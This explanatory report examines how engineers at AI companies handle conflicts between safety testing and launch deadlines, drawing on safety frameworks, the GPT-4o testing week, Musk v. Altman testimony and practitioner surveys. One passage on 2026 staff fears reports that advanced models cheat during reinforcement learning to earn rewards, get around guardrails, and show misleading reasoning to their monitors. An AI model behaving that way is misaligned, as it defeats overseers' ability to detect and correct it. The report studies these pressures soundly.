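# How individual engineers at AI companies resolve conflicts between safety and deadlines

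## Where does safety work run into a release date?

Before companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind launch a large AI model, staff test it for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. These tests are called safety evaluations. The company usually has a launch date in mind by then. Some engineers and researchers have concluded that a model needed more testing or a stronger safeguard than the date allowed, and have had to decide what to do.

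The large developers partly answer this question in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks a company tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as voluntary, first appeared in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some jurisdictions have passed laws since 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules apply to companies and leave the individual engineer's choice largely open.

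### From the end of training to release

A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Engineers then train it further to produce a candidate for release. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results the company wants.

Safety evaluation comes next, though some of it starts earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests on every covered model to see whether it could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research itself. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people attack the model as a malicious user would. Outsiders sometimes take part. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company gave the UK AI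 Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

Outsiders can't always tell who does this work inside a company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

When testers find a problem, other people have to fix it. Training engineers can retrain the model to refuse certain requests, and product engineers can put filters and monitors around it. The testers then test it again, because a fix can fail and retraining changes the model. OpenAI gathers the evidence on its fixes into a Safeguards Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak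 and propose better ones.

Staff write the system card, the report on testing and risks that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* came out on the same day as the models it covers and disclosed that OpenAI was treating them as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. Other cards come late. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and a spokesperson said the model had undergone pre-release testing. A missing card therefore proves little about whether anyone ran the tests, but outsiders can't check without it.

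The last point is the release review, where a named person or committee decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI states that it cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A tester's finding reaches the decision-maker through a report and a recommendation, and the decision-maker may overrule both. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases.

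During 2026 OpenAI moved some of its safety checks earlier. Its framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of capability, and during development for one at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, led the company to conclude overnight that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, the company had decided that the model met the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and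 external deployment. An engineer can now face a conflict between safety and a deadline well before any launch, over whether a training run may continue.

### Who sets the date, and what happens when training runs late

Safety frameworks focus more on the order of events than on how long each should take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists when and how often companies must run tests as a shared element, but OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days for testing.

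Executives choose the release date under pressure from several sides. A rival's launch, or a rumour of one, makes each week of delay look damaging. An annual developer conference may fall before the model is ready. Large customers plan their own products around a promised release, and investors want revenue from the computing power they have paid for. The companies acknowledge some of this pressure. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives that as a reason for publishing its safety goals. OpenAI cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, and wants its advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

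When training runs late and the launch date is fixed, the delay shortens testing. In a hypothetical schedule, a company plans twelve weeks of training and three weeks of testing, with the launch at the end of week fifteen. Testers will look for problems in the first week of testing, engineers will fix them in the second, and testers will check the fixes in the third. Then training takes two weeks longer than planned. The company has already announced the launch, so it keeps the date, which leaves one week for testing, as long as the plan allowed just for finding problems.

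The training team overran its schedule by a sixth, and the testers lost two thirds of their time as a result. Testing comes last, so earlier delays shorten it. The lost weeks included the time for fixing problems and retesting. The first round of tests now ends on launch day, too late to fix any problems it finds before release.

Shortened tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and methods may reveal more. Testers with less time will probably find fewer dangerous abilities, so fewer will appear in the report that reaches the chief executive.

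Companies can reduce the time pressure before a release by testing unfinished versions. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries and speaking a total of 45 languages, worked on snapshots of its GPT-4o model for several months before the 2024 launch. People familiar with the work later complained to reporters that the final safety tests had to fit into a single week. Both accounts can be true, because the finished model still has to be tested after the snapshots.

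### Three conflicts that look alike

In the schedule above, the dispute is about time. The safety tests have not finished, so nobody knows yet whether the model is safe enough. More weeks of testing would settle the question.

Another dispute arises when tests find a flaw that the engineer considers serious but the people who decide on the release consider tolerable. Extra time helps here only if somebody has a fix in mind. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it. That leaves open what is acceptable, and the *Preparedness Framework* makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that gives some users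 bad medical advice would fall below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves such harms to its other safety processes.

Rivals can also affect the safety standard a release must meet. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

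Some people think the company should not be building the system at all. They object to its strategy, so a longer test period would not resolve their disagreement. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An engineer could reject that argument without objecting to the test schedule.

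Resignation letters are often about this last kind of disagreement. They matter, but a reader who counts each one as a case of deadline pressure will overestimate how much of that pressure there is. In practice, one kind of conflict can lead to another. If a team cuts testing short and finds a flaw on the last day, someone is left to tolerate it.

### What an engineer can do

An engineer who thinks a launch is coming too soon has roughly seven options.

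- Stay silent and carry on with the work.
- Negotiate with a manager or the product team for more time, a smaller launch or an added safeguard.
- Escalate, which means taking the concern past one's own manager through a route inside the company, such as the compliance team named in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).
- Refuse to do a particular task, or to sign a particular document.
- Act jointly with colleagues, through a petition, an open letter or a union.
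- Report outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.
- Leave, with or without a public explanation.

Some of the options on this list are whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. Every option listed after silence carries some risk of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern.

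The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* provides the standard way to sort such choices. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, discourages people from leaving and can make them more willing to speak up, although a loyal person may also just wait and hope. Negotiating, escalating, acting jointly and reporting outside are all forms of voice. Refusal fits less neatly, because the engineer keeps the job but withdraws from one part of it.

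Hirschman also saw that exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. But the members who care most about quality may be the first to go, and the organisation then loses the people most likely to object next time. A resignation on principle from a safety team may therefore make the next launch easier to rush.

### How far to trust the evidence

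Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from people with a stake in the story. Sworn testimony is the best source on what happened at a particular launch, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and questioners can press for detail. It is still one person's memory, though, and is much stronger when documents from the time support it.

Resignation statements come from named people who saw the company from inside and have usually given up pay to leave. But these people choose what to include, may owe the company confidentiality, and often describe a general direction without naming a specific release. Non-disparagement clauses can also distort the record by keeping people quiet. Anthropic now promises that its own clauses won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Where a company has made no such promise, silence from former employees is hard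 to interpret.

Anonymous reporting ranks a little lower. A good reporter knows who the source is and looks for a second one, but readers can't verify this, and an anonymous source risks little by acting on a grudge. The order isn't rigid, though, and an article based on internal documents and several independent sources deserves more belief than a vague farewell post. Claims in a lawsuit that no court has tested rank lowest, because a complaint presents one side's case and is written to win, and a settlement can end the matter before anyone examines the facts.

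Surveys can show how common an experience is, but their results depend on who chose to respond and whether the questions asked what people did or what they imagine they would do. Company policies document the rules but are poor evidence of what happens in the last week before a launch.

All of these sources miss the cases where an engineer quietly won a delay. If an engineer asks for another week and the manager agrees, the launch can move from one unannounced date to another without outsiders noticing. The company has little reason to publicise a flaw it has fixed, and the engineer has no reason to sue, resign or call a journalist. The public record therefore leans towards failures, but it also omits engineers who quietly gave way, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate or to infer that the unrecorded successes are numerous.

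### What counts as a changed decision

Some supports for engineers may be popular without changing anything, so a stricter test is whether they changed a company's decision. A decision counts as changed if the company delayed, narrowed or stopped a release, added a safeguard, or altered a policy, and the record links that change to the support.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI attributed the pause to the test results on Astra, rapid progress in its research, and a cyberattack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face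 that involved other OpenAI models. But it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which leaves the attack's role somewhat unclear.

The pause is evidence that written thresholds work, because the *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt when a model reaches the Critical level and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. The pause's other causes weaken this evidence somewhat. The pause is not evidence that internal escalation works, because OpenAI's account mentions no employee who raised a concern. Staff may well have argued for the pause in private, but we have no record of it.

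## What pressures have AI staff described in testimony and to reporters?

The best-documented case of AI staff complaining that they had too little time is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That summer the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers had compressed the model's evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Company leaders had set the launch date, and some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet it. Employees complained, but the launch went ahead.

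The GPT-4o launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new testing rules for catastrophic risks, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three objected that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Staff expected the model to pass, and none of them told the Post that OpenAI had found a danger and ignored it. They were dismayed that the company treated its own safety procedure as an afterthought.

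A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and raised it with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then spent the last few weeks rehearsing. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

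Negotiations like this usually stay private. This one secured a fallback, so a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between cancelling the launch and shipping a flawed model. But the fallback added no time to think, and a week can be long enough to run every planned test yet too short to work out what a strange result means.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. The preparedness representative recalled the team concluding, "Let's not do it again." Held added that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. Withholding features did narrow the release, but nobody has linked that decision to the complaints. The promise of more time looks more like a response to them.

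Two former OpenAI employees described a wider pattern. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke on a podcast of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. In September 2024 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in its testing, and that it might miss dangerous abilities in later models. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so his first-hand knowledge is of earlier work. His account is useful additional evidence, although claims about a general pattern are harder to check than claims about a particular week.

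### From six months to a few days

Other anonymous testers' accounts suggest that OpenAI kept its promise of more time for less than a year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate its most powerful models. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which relays the Financial Times report, quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and said more caution was needed. Some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

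OpenAI said it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final versions of its models. This is a fair reply to part of the complaint, because software can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. The drop in testing time from six months to a few days therefore overstates how much testing the company gave up. The reply is weaker on the rest of the complaint, because people still have to follow up odd results, invent new attacks and check that fixes work.

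Both reports are now dated, and a comparable figure for 2026 is hard to find. The pace of releases gives a rough idea of current testing times. Tech Brew (2026) counted over 20 model updates from OpenAI in the year to February, and five major models from Anthropic. If OpenAI had tested each update for six months, as it did GPT-4, it would have had about ten in testing at any moment. Many of the updates were presumably small. Six months can hardly still be the norm, but we can't infer from the count whether the norm is now three days or six weeks.

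Better evidence that test results can delay a release comes from 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after a few days of tests raised alarm about the model's hacking ability. A delay was public by 10 August, when Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally". On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

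A short test can stop a launch if the result is bad enough, but it is much less informative when it finds nothing. The complaints of 2024 and 2025 were about short tests that found nothing.

### Musk v. Altman: the case and its interests

Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit about a different issue, OpenAI's purpose as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who invested $38 million in OpenAI's first years, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning that purpose. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Musk sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and could also benefit by hindering a competitor, because he has his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI argued that the suit was primarily an attempt to undermine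 a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep AI's dangers out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Safety came up anyway, mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission and whether Altman was honest. Neither side had much reason to ask how long testers needed for a particular model, which may be why the testimony contains so little about schedules.

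### Rosie Campbell and the India test

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The team thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that surpasses people at many tasks, and how to reduce them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell told the jury that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company would dissolve her team. She testified that it also broke up the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. OpenAI gave the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left.

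OpenAI's lawyers drew several concessions from Campbell. She acknowledged that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, according to a Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She had supported Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023, because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff and work would end up at Microsoft.

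These concessions hurt Musk more than Campbell's account. They make it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless by the industry's standards, or that she bore Altman a grudge. They don't weaken her description of how the company changed, but most of that description concerns a strategic disagreement over what OpenAI chose to work on. It doesn't show that anyone lacked time before a launch.

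Campbell also said that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Microsoft describes the board as a joint body with OpenAI and dates the board's processes to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels at which the board must review a model before its first release.

The fullest account of the India test comes from a New Yorker investigation. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a Madhyamam article that draws on it, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

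Microsoft first told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, then confirmed after the New Yorker published that they had. In 2023, a spokesperson had told Semafor that Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That statement could be true of 2020 and still leave out what came later. The accounts above show that a safety board shared by two companies failed to hold back one of them. Haste would be an obvious explanation for the India test, but the accounts do not establish it.

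### Mira Murati on skipping the safety board

On 6 May the jury watched a recorded deposition by Murati, who had by then left OpenAI. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

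Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Press accounts conflict on whether the model then went to the board. As chief technology officer, Murati could check with the general counsel directly, but an engineer several levels down who was told that the lawyers had waived a review would probably have believed it and kept preparing the launch.

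Murati said that her problem with Altman was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to a report that Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reproduces. In 2023, she too had wanted him to return. She now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, so she has an interest of her own, although she testified under penalty of perjury.

Former directors supported parts of these accounts. McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before launch. Helen Toner first learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Shivon Zilis said the entire board had raised concerns about that launch, though she is the mother of four of Musk's children. Toner added that ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main worry when it removed Altman.

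Musk's side also paid an expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, who testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He based this opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so it is not evidence that the review was skipped.

### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Altman denied the charge of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, and he attributed the conflict to misunderstandings. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He told the court that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter is well placed to judge OpenAI's recent practice, but he joined the board in August 2024, after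 the GPT-4o launch and the events that Murati and McCauley described.

On 18 May the nine jurors found for OpenAI, deciding only that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

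OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether the company had let safety slip. The verdict therefore doesn't change how much weight her testimony and Campbell's deserve. Both had direct knowledge and testified under oath, but in a case that a competitor paid for.

### The fears of 2026

By late 2026, some staff doubted that more testing would help. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem has a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also argued about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use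 only.

The sources gave technical reasons. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before acting. The most advanced models now show less of their reasoning, and some have produced a misleading version for the people monitoring them. An extra week of testing reveals little if a model can fool its testers. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully".

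Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic also said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security. It did not say whether any employee had asked for the delay.

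Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, so Mills was probably not hearing from just a few malcontents. But all of them are anonymous, some are outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The sources also don't identify a launch that went ahead over an objection.

Some people have said similar things under their own names. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in a statement attached to the Pacing the Frontier petition that the speed of AI development "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. This suggests that some leaders share their staff's worries. Fortune (2026), in an article on the resignation of the Anthropic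 researcher Coxon, also quoted a speaker named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior researchers don't necessarily decide on releases, so both Marks and Mills's sources may be right.

Almost all the accounts so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic, with far fewer from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Andrew Strait, formerly an ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post in 2024 that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal safety policies, but he was commenting on the industry, not on a launch he had worked on. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk, xAI's owner, whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and then whether xAI suffered from that risk. Musk answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The shortage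 of accounts is not good evidence that staff at these three companies have more time, because they have not had a trial like the one that made OpenAI's disputes public.

### Dates, rivals, staffing, authority and standing

Fixed deadlines are the best-documented pressure. Critics and an OpenAI representative both confirmed that testing of GPT-4o took one week, and disagreed only about whether that was enough. The reasons for the deadlines are harder to establish, because staff who explain them are usually guessing what executives were thinking.

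AI staff usually guess that the pressure comes from rivals. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The companies' behavior offers some support for this. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over safety limits. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An engineer who asks for a delay can expect to hear that another company will take the customer. By September OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gives executives another reason to dislike missed deadlines.

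Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition, though. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, while Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

The evidence doesn't establish that pre-release testing is understaffed. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams, and in February 2026 its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). All three worked on long-term questions, so closing them may show what the company values, but it doesn't show a shortage of people to test models before release. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers everything from guardrails to investigations, and nobody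 has said how many of them a launch requires.

The most serious sworn evidence is about unclear authority, which gets less attention than deadlines. The chief executive told Murati that a review was unnecessary, but the general counsel told her something different. In India, one partner deployed a model that the joint board had not cleared. Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch by accident. These people needed to know who could say no and whether anyone would listen, rather than more time. An engineer in that position can't easily object that a step is missing, because a superior may already have waived it or may claim it was waived.

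Fear for one's standing is the hardest pressure to document because it keeps people quiet. The Post's three sources would not give their names. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so those workers could warn regulators and the public.

Josh Achiam testified about objecting to Musk's plans in front of OpenAI's whole staff in February 2018, when Achiam was a researcher there. Musk had told the meeting that he was leaving and would pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam told him that racing to build it looked unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues gave him a golden trophy of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, presented it. Eight years later, Achiam is OpenAI's chief futurist and holds a stake in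 the company worth more than $50 million, and he was testifying for OpenAI against Musk. Musk was also already leaving when they argued, so the episode doesn't show what happens when an employee objects to a boss who is staying.

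## How common is the conflict, and what do engineers usually do?

The accounts so far come from a few dozen people at a handful of companies, and trials and news stories focus on the dramatic cases. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI products to find out what is ordinary. Most of these studies concern responsible AI work, the name many companies give to work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of their products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, more than 120 of which report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

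### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that were based on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry. They excluded papers that only presented a tool, and studies of general software engineering. The oldest papers they found date from 2019.

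The figure of 120 covers more than deadline pressure, because a company can put responsible AI work last in hiring or budgets without anyone having to rush a test. Deng and colleagues cite far fewer studies about time specifically. Four describe staff who have to work within timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams set. In two of the four, practitioners said they had time only for surface-level checks for bias and could have gone deeper with more time.

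The review cites six studies in which leaders pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. It cites another six that connect understaffing with burnout, because people take on work outside their formal roles to keep the effort going. These citations may be examples rather than a complete count. The review strongly supports a claim about the priority of responsible AI work, but its support for a claim about launch dates is weaker because it shows that disputes over dates recur without measuring how often.

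Researchers used interviews in 106 of the 161 papers, with 27 participants on average. Twenty-eight papers used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show in detail how a launch date limited testing, but not how often this happens. People who volunteer to talk about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do. With so few experiments, it is hard to tell whether any tool or tactic makes a difference, since the teams that adopt one may have been better run to begin with.

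Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria. Microsoft has an interest in how the public sees the industry's responsible AI work. The affiliation matters more for the review's account of progress than for its main finding, which is unflattering to the industry.

Published research suggests some improvement. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. When fairness tests happened, it was usually because one person cared or the public had already noticed a problem. From 2023 on, researchers report dedicated jobs, regular testing procedures and, for some staff, performance targets that include documentation. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and returned to the same people in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards treating AI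 ethics as important.

Awareness of responsible AI has grown faster than the priority it gets. Practitioners in recent studies still report that responsible AI work has far fewer staff than core development, and the problem is worse at startups because they are trying to survive. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a 2021 study by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues identified weak, unaccountable decision-making and a haphazard choice of projects as major obstacles. That study is one of the 161, and papers from 2024 and 2025 describe much the same problems.

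### How many people run into it

Surveys are a better guide to frequency, but most ask about ethical concerns in general and only touch on deadlines. Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019) summarises a survey of more than 1,000 UK technology workers. Of these, 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they felt could harm people or society, and 18% of that group, or about one in twenty of all respondents, left their jobs as a result.

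The figures for people working in AI were much higher. 59% said they had worked on products they felt might harm society, and 27% of those had quit as a result. If these figures hold, about one AI worker in six had left a job over such a worry. Doteveryone, the think tank behind the survey, doesn't give the size of the AI group in its summary, and in a 2019 sample of this kind it may have been small. The worries also ranged from addictive products and job losses to inadequate testing before release, and only the last clearly involves a conflict between safety and deadlines.

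Among workers who raised concerns about a potentially harmful product decision, inside or outside the company, 79% were happy with the outcome, which contrasts with the gloomier interviews. People may speak up mainly when they expect to be heard, so the figure may leave out those who kept quiet because they expected to be ignored. Workers could also be happy with the outcome even if the decision didn't change. Still, the figure is probably far higher than a reader would guess from whistleblowers' accounts alone.

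More recent surveys also find that unease is common. In 2024, a research firm surveyed 421 software developers for a paper by researchers in Oslo, which IT Brew covers in *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. However, regret can come long after a launch and need not involve any dispute at the time.

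For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked which of four considerations counted most when the respondent's employer developed new features. Of the 180 who answered, 103 chose high-quality standards, a category that included safety, and only 22 chose meeting deadlines for market release. Fourteen of those 22 said the focus on deadlines interfered with ethical considerations.

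Taken at face value, this means that deadlines are seldom the top priority, but usually crowd out ethics when they are. However, the sample of 22 people is too small to be reliable, and the answers may be skewed because most people would like to say that their employer puts "high-quality standards" first.

Olson and colleagues also asked what people could do about the problems they saw. Of those who reported ethical issues in their employer's software, about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. About a fifth rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues, and 27% said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the product. People who often spoke up also reported more influence. Speaking up may give people influence, or they may keep doing it only where somebody listens.

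These percentages don't transfer easily to an AI company. Olson and colleagues did not restrict the survey to AI, and for its second round they deliberately sought out women, people of colour and residents of the Global South. Black respondents, who made up more than a third of the sample, were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had influenced the product. A sample resembling the staff of a large Californian developer might well produce less encouraging percentages.

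Surveys can also miss conflicts that engineers never noticed. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. An engineer who shortens a test to fit the schedule and thinks of it as ordinary planning won't report a conflict.

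A large minority of technology workers, and perhaps a majority of those in AI, have worked on something they thought might do harm. We don't know how many of them thought a particular launch was coming too soon.

### What AI practitioners say about deadlines

Small interview studies help explain how a worry about harm turns into a conflict over deadlines. For *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), a doctoral dissertation about bias in AI, Malone-Gawu interviewed practitioners for 45 to 75 minutes each. A consultant said, "Ethical vetting slows things down and becomes secondary to delivery timelines." A data scientist said people can't always act on the bias they see: "You can point it out, but must still deliver the product." But one participant described a team that had successfully built ethics checks into its normal development cycle.

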